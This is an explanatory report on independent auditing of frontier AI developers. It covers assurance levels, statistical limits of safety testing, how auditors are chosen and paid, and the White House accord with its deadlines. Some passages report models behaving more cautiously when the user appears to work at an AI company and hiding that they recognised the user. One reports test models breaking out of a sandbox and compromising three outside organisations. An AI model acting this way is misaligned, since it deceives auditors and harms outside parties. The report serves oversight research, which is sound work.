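People have drawn different conclusions from much the same evidence. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met it. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The audit narrowed the disagreement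 to whether Anthropic was slightly above or slightly below the threshold. That is useful, but the remaining uncertainty would be awkward if a legal penalty depended on the answer.

### Levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same reassuring conclusion but differ greatly in how much readers should trust them. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit was and what could still be wrong.

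| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it might support | What it could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through the company's interface, and selected documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system can dependably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only expert prompting brings out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
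| 2, moderate | Months at least; internal records, interviews across the company, and models without their safeguards | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure this time | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | The auditor can see every major training run, and computing records show no hidden ones above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties |
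| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, inspections at short notice, and checks built into the hardware | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying hard to evade them | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

Up to level 2, auditors can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. From level 3 upwards, they also try to catch lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought that level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

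The higher levels of audit need technology that isn't yet available, such as a reliable way to account for all of a company's computing power so that it can't train a model in secret. Money is probably a smaller obstacle. An audit is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1, $1 million or more at level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, though these figures are very uncertain. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest far more than that in embedded evaluation.

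METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn matched a level 2 audit in its length and use of interviews, but it covered only one subject and did not examine the company's safeguards against theft or misuse. Embedded evaluators could come closer to level 3 because they stay for years, but level 3 also requires that auditors have the authority to examine any system or decision and that someone other than the company pays them.

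If rival companies agree to slow down under Amodei's plan, the obvious way to cheat is to train a powerful model in secret. An audit at level 1 or 2 can't rule that out. Brundage and colleagues think checking an agreement between the United States and China might require level 4, the level furthest from existing. Embedded evaluators could start verifying a company's safety promises fairly soon, but proving to a suspicious rival that the company was keeping to a slower pace would take stronger methods.

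### What a clean test result proves

If an auditor runs 3,000 tests on a model's safeguards and sees no failures, the safeguards could still fail occasionally. If the tests are independent and drawn at random from the kind of use being audited, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that use is below about 1 in 1,000.

If the safeguards fail at random in a fraction p of uses, the chance that n independent tests find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to 5 percent once p times n reaches about 3. After n tests without a failure, an auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

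With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.1 percent. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The auditor would need about three million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a million uses.

A company might accept 10,000 slightly rude replies from a model, but a single usable set of instructions for a pathogen could be catastrophic. For the most serious risks, passing a few thousand tests is very weak evidence that the model is acceptably safe.

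The calculation also relies on assumptions that favour the company. It assumes that the tests are independent, but an auditor may write 100 scenarios and reword each one thirty times. If the rewordings do not affect the outcome, the 3,000 tests amount to only 100, and the upper bound rises to about 3 percent. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the grader misses half of the failures, the bound doubles.

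A more serious difference between real use and the tests is that attackers look for the kinds of request most likely to get through, share the ones that work, and try again when they fail. Even with a failure rate of 0.1 percent per attempt, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A new filter or tool can also change the failure rate after the audit. The 0.1 percent figure therefore applies only to uses that resemble the tests, and the rate in real use can be higher.

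### Whether measurement can keep pace

More tests won't help much if the tests have become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the tasks behind METR's original time-horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and that rapid progress made new tasks necessary. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the evaluator can set a lower bound on its ability but can't tell how far the model exceeds it.

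By November, Kinniment and colleagues were warning in their title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". Part of the difficulty is the length of the tasks. Evaluators have to get skilled people to do a task to find out how hard it is for people. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours will pass 200 hours in less than a year. A person would then need more than five working weeks for each attempt, and couldn't finish even one during a few weeks of pre-release testing.

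The best measurements cover the kinds of work that are easiest to mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Automatic checking also lets companies train models intensively on such work, and Epoch AI cautions that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. An auditor has much less evidence about whether a model has good judgement about which experiment to run next.

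Audits are also harder because models can change their behaviour depending on who seems to be using them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August test in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder for auditors to spot.

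Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around thirty AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour without the model detecting them. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real conversations don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need tests to look for rare disasters that haven't happened yet, and samples from real use to check whether those tests were realistic.

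Auditors are also in short supply. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. Demand is rising, and a law can require audits much faster than anyone can train auditors. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

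### Checking conduct when model tests are weak

Audits can be useful even when tests of a model are weak, because an auditor can learn a lot about a company without predicting what its model will do. Records can show whether a bad result reached the person who approved the release, and whether anyone fixed the problem afterwards. An auditor can check these facts however capable the model becomes.

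Anthropic's search of its own records in the summer shows what an audit can find in a developer's logs. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into an outside system, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its past cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had reached the internet from a testing environment and compromised the systems of three outside organisations, CFO Dive reported. Anthropic could find this by reading its logs, without a better theory of AI behaviour, but it did so only after OpenAI's disclosure. An outside auditor with a duty to sample those logs might have found the break-ins sooner.

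*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers auditors a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions to find out whether those people did their jobs, and a scale for rating both the process and the results. The approach suits large companies, where a warning from the team that runs a test can easily fail to reach the executive who sets the release date.

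Checking companies' conduct can also help governments write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify what they say. Governments then learn which practices work before they write stricter requirements. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows the right standard, though it means accepting some risk while the evidence comes in.

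An audit of a company's conduct can't rule out that the company has released a dangerous model. The company might run every test it promised and record the results honestly, but miss the danger because the tests were poor. Such an audit is much better at exposing a company that had evidence of danger and released the model anyway, and an auditor can do that without determining how dangerous the model was.

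## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who finds that a company released a model despite evidence of danger has to be willing to say so in writing. This is harder when the company chose the auditor, pays them and can hire someone else next year. Letting companies choose their auditors also allows evaluator shopping, in which a company looks for the evaluator who will ask the least and judge the most generously.

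Evaluator shopping can work even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators disagree in good faith about how many successful attacks make a safeguard inadequate. A company that hires the most tolerant of them gets an honest report and a better result than the other two would have given. Readers can't compare that report with the ones the other two would have written. Over several years, the strict evaluators lose business, and the rest notice that strictness is the reason.

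Credit ratings offer some evidence that payment can influence a rater's judgment. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

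AI companies can also withhold access to their models. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but Lawrence Chan, a former employee, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers told Axios that they now got days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers also often had to share a single connection with tight limits on use. Chan thought these problems came from relying on voluntary access, so an evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access.

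Companies can refuse evaluators. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Within days, the company had promised to let other evaluators into its offices. This doesn't show that Anthropic wanted an easier evaluator, but companies can shop for one only because they can turn some evaluators down and accept others.

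### From free choice to government inspection

Companies currently choose their auditors freely, and the White House accord, which sets a year-end deadline, also leaves each company to hire its own. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators usually negotiate contracts individually and in confidence, and that outsiders sometimes don't learn who the evaluator was. Companies also try to shape the work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but it could also delay a finding that is merely embarrassing. Standard contracts would at least stop companies from favouring whichever evaluator accepts the weakest terms.

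A government or professional body could instead limit the choice to licensed evaluators. This would keep out incompetent and sham auditors. But a company could still pick the most lenient licensed evaluator, and all of them would still have a reason to please clients.

If an outside body assigns the auditor, the company can't choose its own. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. An evaluator's next job would depend on its rating rather than on whether the last company liked its report. But the agency would gain influence over evaluators, so it would matter a lot who did the rating and whether they published their reasons.

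If the company still pays the evaluator assigned to it, it can haggle over the fee or press for a narrower audit. A common fund, paid for by a levy on all developers or by the government, would prevent this, but someone would have to control it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that proposals modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, assume industry funding and so raise immediate concerns about conflicts of interest. A levy fixed by law would be safer than contributions that companies could cut after a bad year.

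Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. But an August 2026 essay in Fortune points out that insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Insurers would therefore need information from audits before they could sensibly pay for them. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which way of paying works best and recommended none, but they wanted progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026.

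Government inspectors have no private client to please, and the law can give them the right to enter premises and demand records. Anthropic writes that a government agency could eventually supplement or even replace private evaluators. But officials who want their country's companies to win a technological race, or who dislike a particular chief executive, may not judge a model fairly. Secrecy makes such bias harder to detect. Semafor reported that organisations from the left and the right had asked the Trump administration to release an AI security framework that it had declined to publish.

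### Anthropic's rule on financial ties

Anthropic's framework would require each large developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the developer. The people conducting the review could have no major conflicts of interest. Evaluators would certify their independence, which might include disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and employment. A government agency could take action if the evaluator was not independent enough, or had too little time or access to do the job well.

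These are requirements, but rating and random assignment are only things that agencies "could" do. A law could therefore meet all the framework's requirements and still let each company choose its evaluator.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how much depends on the definition of a financial interest. Shares in Anthropic would clearly count, but it is less clear whether fees would. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client for a material part of their revenue, and note that other fields often draw the line at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. Accenture would be well below that line even if it received all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, because $200 million a year is about 0.3 percent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

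A specialist that worked only for frontier developers would struggle to meet the limit on fees, because it would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15 percent of its income. There are hardly that many leading developers in the United States. The limit therefore favours large consultancies, and it would not cover other ties to the company, such as Accenture's heavy use of Anthropic's programming tool. Brundage and colleagues also call for a strict separation between auditing and other services, which would rule out an auditor that sold consulting to its client but might still allow one that depended on the client's product.

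### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. These rules already amounted to a licensed list with compulsory rotation. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

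The system worked badly. Plants and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than taking the readings cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed half of the plants in a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

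- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20 percent.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate when compared with the technicians'.

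Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, and auditors reported pollution levels 50 to 70 percent higher than under the old one. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the result.

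Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pollution levels. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved them for large violations. Because the researchers introduced the four changes together, they couldn't separate the effect of each, but other evidence suggested that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

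The Gujarat result that probably carries over best to AI is that the terms of the work affected how honestly the same auditor reported. A company may answer worries about independence by pointing to its evaluator's good reputation, but this result suggests that reputation alone doesn't ensure honest reporting. The result also counts against relying only on a list of licensed auditors, because Gujarat had one.

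The repeat visits are harder to copy in AI audits. A technician can return to the same chimney and take another reading. A second AI evaluator can likewise rerun a test on a saved copy of a model or check a sample of logs, but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will escape human control. Paying evaluators for accuracy could therefore work for narrow facts, but hardly for an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic's proposal comes closest with a rating for rigorous reasoning, though an evaluator can reason rigorously and still be wrong.

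Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. If only two or three teams can follow a frontier training run, a lottery will keep picking the same ones. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. If nobody had comparable powers over AI companies, more honest audit reports might not change the companies' behaviour much.

### What changed after Enron

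The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from consulting and other services to Enron than from auditing it. After the collapse, the United States tightened its supervision of accounting firms, but companies still paid their own auditors.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board is a private non-profit body that decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them. The act also restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress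 didn't adopt this. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million, mostly from a fee on listed companies. Companies also had to pay for new checks of their internal financial controls, which cost many of them much more than expected.

Supervision did not solve the underlying problem. Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditors were still rubber-stamping accounts before the 2008 crisis, and that audits in general have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. They nevertheless want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards. They also cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally, a rule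 that would be easy to copy.

An AI version of the accounting board could be much smaller, because it would oversee the auditors of a few developers instead of thousands of companies. Staffing it would be harder than funding it, because an inspector who can judge the quality of METR's work would need much the same skills as METR's own staff, and there are few such people to hire.

### How many evaluators there are, and who funds them

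In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety assessment. METR had about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had substantially fewer resources. Accenture is a very large employer, but its arrival may not add many people who already know how to do this work.

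Eight organisations in the United States and Britain, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Under the forum's first standard, evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and their pay should not depend on the results. An Illinois law will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This will increase demand for auditors even if the supply does not grow.

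Evaluators get most of their money from philanthropy and from AI companies. METR acknowledges that companies have given it free use of their models. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024 among its paid work.

Philanthropic money comes from a small group of donors. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, estimates that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40 percent of the funding it could track. That total covers far more than audits, so it is only a rough guide to who funds them. The Next Web linked a Coefficient Giving grant to one of the two outside organisations that investigated OpenAI's July incident.

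The donors' wealth may soon come from the audited companies. The Next Web reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected around $40 billion a year in new giving from AI wealth if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, and *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the question of what happens if such giving becomes the main support of the organisations meant to oversee Anthropic. Even if a donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares never interfered, a damaging report could lower the share price and, with it, the evaluator's budget. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* recommends that no evaluator should depend on a single funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

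People also move between AI companies and auditing organizations. Brundage left OpenAI and founded AVERI, an institute that promotes and pilots frontier AI audits. METR disclosed on a 2024 page, *Holden Karnofsky*, that Karnofsky, then its unpaid adviser, was married to Anthropic's president. He later joined Anthropic. Such moves are hard to avoid when most of the expertise is inside the companies, and former employees often know where to look for problems.

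The usual remedy is a cooling-off period before someone who leaves a company may audit it, or someone who leaves an auditor may join its client. Anthropic, in its framework, and Brundage and colleagues both favour this. Former employees may also hold shares in the company, which they often can't sell quickly if it is private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other specialists contribute if they disclosed theirs. This is a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce, provided the lead auditor actually directs the audit.

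### Doubts about the evaluators' independence

Some critics think rules about money miss the main problem. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay aligned with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies but are not. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that others have attacked evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, has the same worry.

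Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that since its first version, Anthropic's safety policy has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Khlaaf was criticising the policy, not the company's evaluators, but the criticism also bears on how Anthropic chooses them. A company that sets the subject of an audit also narrows the field of suitable auditors. If it asks only about catastrophes, it will tend to choose people who already consider catastrophes the main concern. Even if they own no shares in the company and accept no fees from it, they may share its view of which harms matter.

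Evaluators defend their independence mainly by citing the terms they work under. METR says that in its spring pilot the four companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that it had never meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight, and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its priority was to develop the science of evaluation for others to use. These replies deal well with the charge that companies write METR's conclusions, or that METR exaggerates its role. They don't answer Edwards or Chiodo, who worry about what an evaluator comes to believe after months of working inside a company. Rotating the people on an embedded team would help with that, but the team would lose some of what they had learned.

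### Who is liable for a wrong audit

If an auditor wrongly approves a model and it hurts someone, that person would most naturally sue the developer. Anthropic's framework would keep that option open. It says that complying with a federal scheme should not by itself give a developer immunity from liability under state law, or even a presumption against it. A company could still present a clean audit in court as evidence that it had been careful.

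The auditor's own liability is less settled. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but a company that received an undeservedly good report has little reason to complain until something goes wrong. Members of the public would find it harder to sue because they have no contract with the auditor. American courts have often limited claims by outsiders against careless accountants, following a 1931 New York case, *Ultramares v. Touche*, in which the judges feared that one mistake could expose an accountant to almost unlimited claims. Investors have some rights under securities law, but these wouldn't help someone harmed by a cyberattack that an audited model made possible.

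Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection, or safe harbours, for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. They warn that such protection must not create a "liability gap", in which an injured person has nobody to hold responsible. Full liability for a catastrophe would bankrupt an organisation of METR's size, and that risk might drive careful evaluators out of the field. Complete immunity would remove one of the few deterrents to approving a model carelessly. Making protection depend on good practice avoids both extremes, but courts would need an agreed standard for a competent frontier AI audit, and the field doesn't have one yet.

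## Voluntary schemes for audits and common standards

Two voluntary efforts could give auditors firmer criteria than the ones they now have to write themselves. In September 2026 six companies made a legally nonbinding promise to President Trump to set up safety controls and have outsiders check them. Three of those companies are also planning a body that would write standards for the industry.

### The four layers of the White House accord

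The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Despite the name, it concerns the models that companies are building now, because "super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

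1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, both in training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
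4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the faults.

Suppose the first layer includes software meant to keep a company's agents inside a test environment. The internal team might stage an escape to see whether the software raises an alarm, and the outside auditor would run its own trials. If the auditor found a flaw in June that was still unfixed in September, the board committee would be expected to ask why.

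The fourth layer could help when executives dismiss safety warnings from their own staff, as reportedly happened at OpenAI. Under the accord, the people who run the controls report to directors as well as managers, so an executive would find it harder to suppress a warning.

But the reports go to the board, and nothing in the four layers obliges a company to show them to a government agency or the public. A board committee may also be less independent than its name suggests. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him.

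The auditor's task is also fairly narrow. The accord lists areas of risk but sets no limit on acceptable risk in any of them. An auditor could therefore report that every control works as intended, even if the company designed the controls to do very little.

### Who wrote the accord and who signed it

Zuckerberg came up with the accord and circulated the draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported his role, and Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, gives more detail. The idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then discussed some principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who gathered support among the other guests before they met Trump for lunch the following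 week. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to two people who spoke to Politico.

Only six of the more than thirty people at the table signed for their companies. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg and Huang also signed.

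Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Microsoft's absence matters because it is developing its own models and holds stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. No Chinese or European developer signed either. A voluntary agreement has no power over companies that stay out, and those that join may come to resent a competitor that avoids the cost.

The accord required little new from at least one signatory, Anthropic, which had named Accenture as an embedded evaluator eleven days earlier. It requires more change from a company that had no outside evaluator, so its main effect may be to bring the less scrutinised signatories closer to what the others were already doing.

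### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, but they took on no new legal duties by signing it. "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" asked Eric Barbry, a French lawyer who spoke to AFP. Barbry considers the audit the strongest measure in the document but points out that it won't stop incidents.

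Barbry also thinks that companies can't just ignore such a code while calls for regulation are growing. A public promise gives journalists, investors and legislators something definite to hold a company to. If one of the six has no auditor in January, anyone can point out that it broke its promise, and members of Congress who want a law will have a new argument for one.

American consumer law may add a little to this pressure. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive their customers, and it has often brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. A company that advertised an external safety audit and never commissioned one would run a similar risk. But much of the accord is too vague for it to be easy to show that a company broke it.

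Trump at first suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". In early October he named four leaders for what he calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders can ask companies to meet and agree on dates with them, but Congress has given the Force no power to demand records or fine anyone.

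The Force began work in mid-October, with a 120-day clock that should run out around February 2027. At the start, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force can't punish a company itself, so the warning's effect depends on what the rest of the government might do.

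The government has a good deal of leverage. It buys AI services and decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Officials could use this leverage much faster than they could win a lawsuit. But because the accord sets no standard penalty, they could also use it against a company they disliked for other reasons and overlook the same lapse by one they favoured.

Supporters of the accord disagree about whether more should follow. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described the accord as a start, and its last paragraph says that writing the four layers into law may make sense over time. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the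 accord a positive step in many ways but said it left questions unanswered.

About a week before the White House lunch, a group of more than twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, said that tests and outside reviews should be compulsory for the most advanced models, AFP reported. The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China were not part of the group.

### The December and January deadlines

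The accord contained no dates, so for two months nobody could have said that a company was late. That changed on 3 December, when the Force and the six companies agreed on a timetable. Stan lists five commitments, and each leaves a great deal to the company:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to | What the company still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is and whether it can delay a release |
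| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Which auditor it hires, what the auditor examines and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls it will build and how soon |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a committee of independent directors to meet and review compliance | Whether the meeting happens on time, since the company only has to aim for it |

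Outsiders can easily check whether a company has met the December deadlines, because it only needs to have a contract with an auditor by 31 December. But a company could sign the contract that day, agree to an audit that takes eighteen months, and keep the report to itself, and it would still meet the deadline. The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit, doesn't require companies to publish the results, and includes no penalty for missing any of the dates.

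The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards, so an auditor may have to start work without knowing what it is auditing against. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due. Unless a company finishes its standards early, its directors will be reviewing plans, because there will have been no time to see whether the controls work.

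The word "minimum" may also mislead. The January standards are internal, so each company will set its own minimum, and there could be six different ones. Common standards would require the companies to agree on a single text or someone else to write it. The companies promised in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but they set no deadline.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

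Plans for a permanent body to write common standards predate the accord. Thomas (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, recalls proposing in April that the government regulate AI through a federally supervised self-regulatory organisation. In June Google adopted the same structure in its policy framework and called it a "FARO". Hassabis's essay of 14 July brought the idea much wider attention, and he told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

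Hassabis wanted the industry to pay for the body because it would need expensive experts and computing power. Its staff would work with government agencies and the US national laboratories on test protocols for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The laboratories would fill a gap, since some of them have long done classified weapons work that AI companies can't easily do themselves.

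The proposal attracted support in Washington, including from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Senator Dave McCormick. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), it appealed to policymakers and executives because they were looking for something between leaving the market alone and drastic measures such as nationalising the companies or imposing a moratorium. Within a week of the essay's publication, the administration was considering its own version. But Claims Journal reported that nobody outside the administration knew what tests it would involve, who would pay for it, or what part the SEC would play.

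That effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. In late September The Information reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

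Certifying auditors could be the Standards Authority's most useful job. All six signatories of the accord need an auditor by the end of December, and no general system yet exists for deciding who is competent to be one. But the Authority will probably not exist in time to certify the first auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would also help decide who is fit to audit them, which brings back the conflict of interest in letting companies choose their own auditors.

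### How FINRA regulates brokers

Both Hassabis and the three companies took FINRA as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 brokers, and its power over them comes from combining private staff with public law.

Federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to belong to FINRA. Until 1983, a brokerage could stay out of FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), but only if it accepted direct supervision by the SEC.

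FINRA writes detailed rules for its members but must file proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them, invites comments and then approves or rejects them. Some routine changes take effect at once, but the SEC can spend up to 240 days on a contested one.

FINRA's examiners visit firms and inspect their books. Its staff can demand documents and testimony from any member, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. When investigators think a firm has broken a rule, they bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

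FINRA membership is compulsory, so a brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. Expulsion from a voluntary scheme would be a much weaker threat, because a former member could carry on as before.

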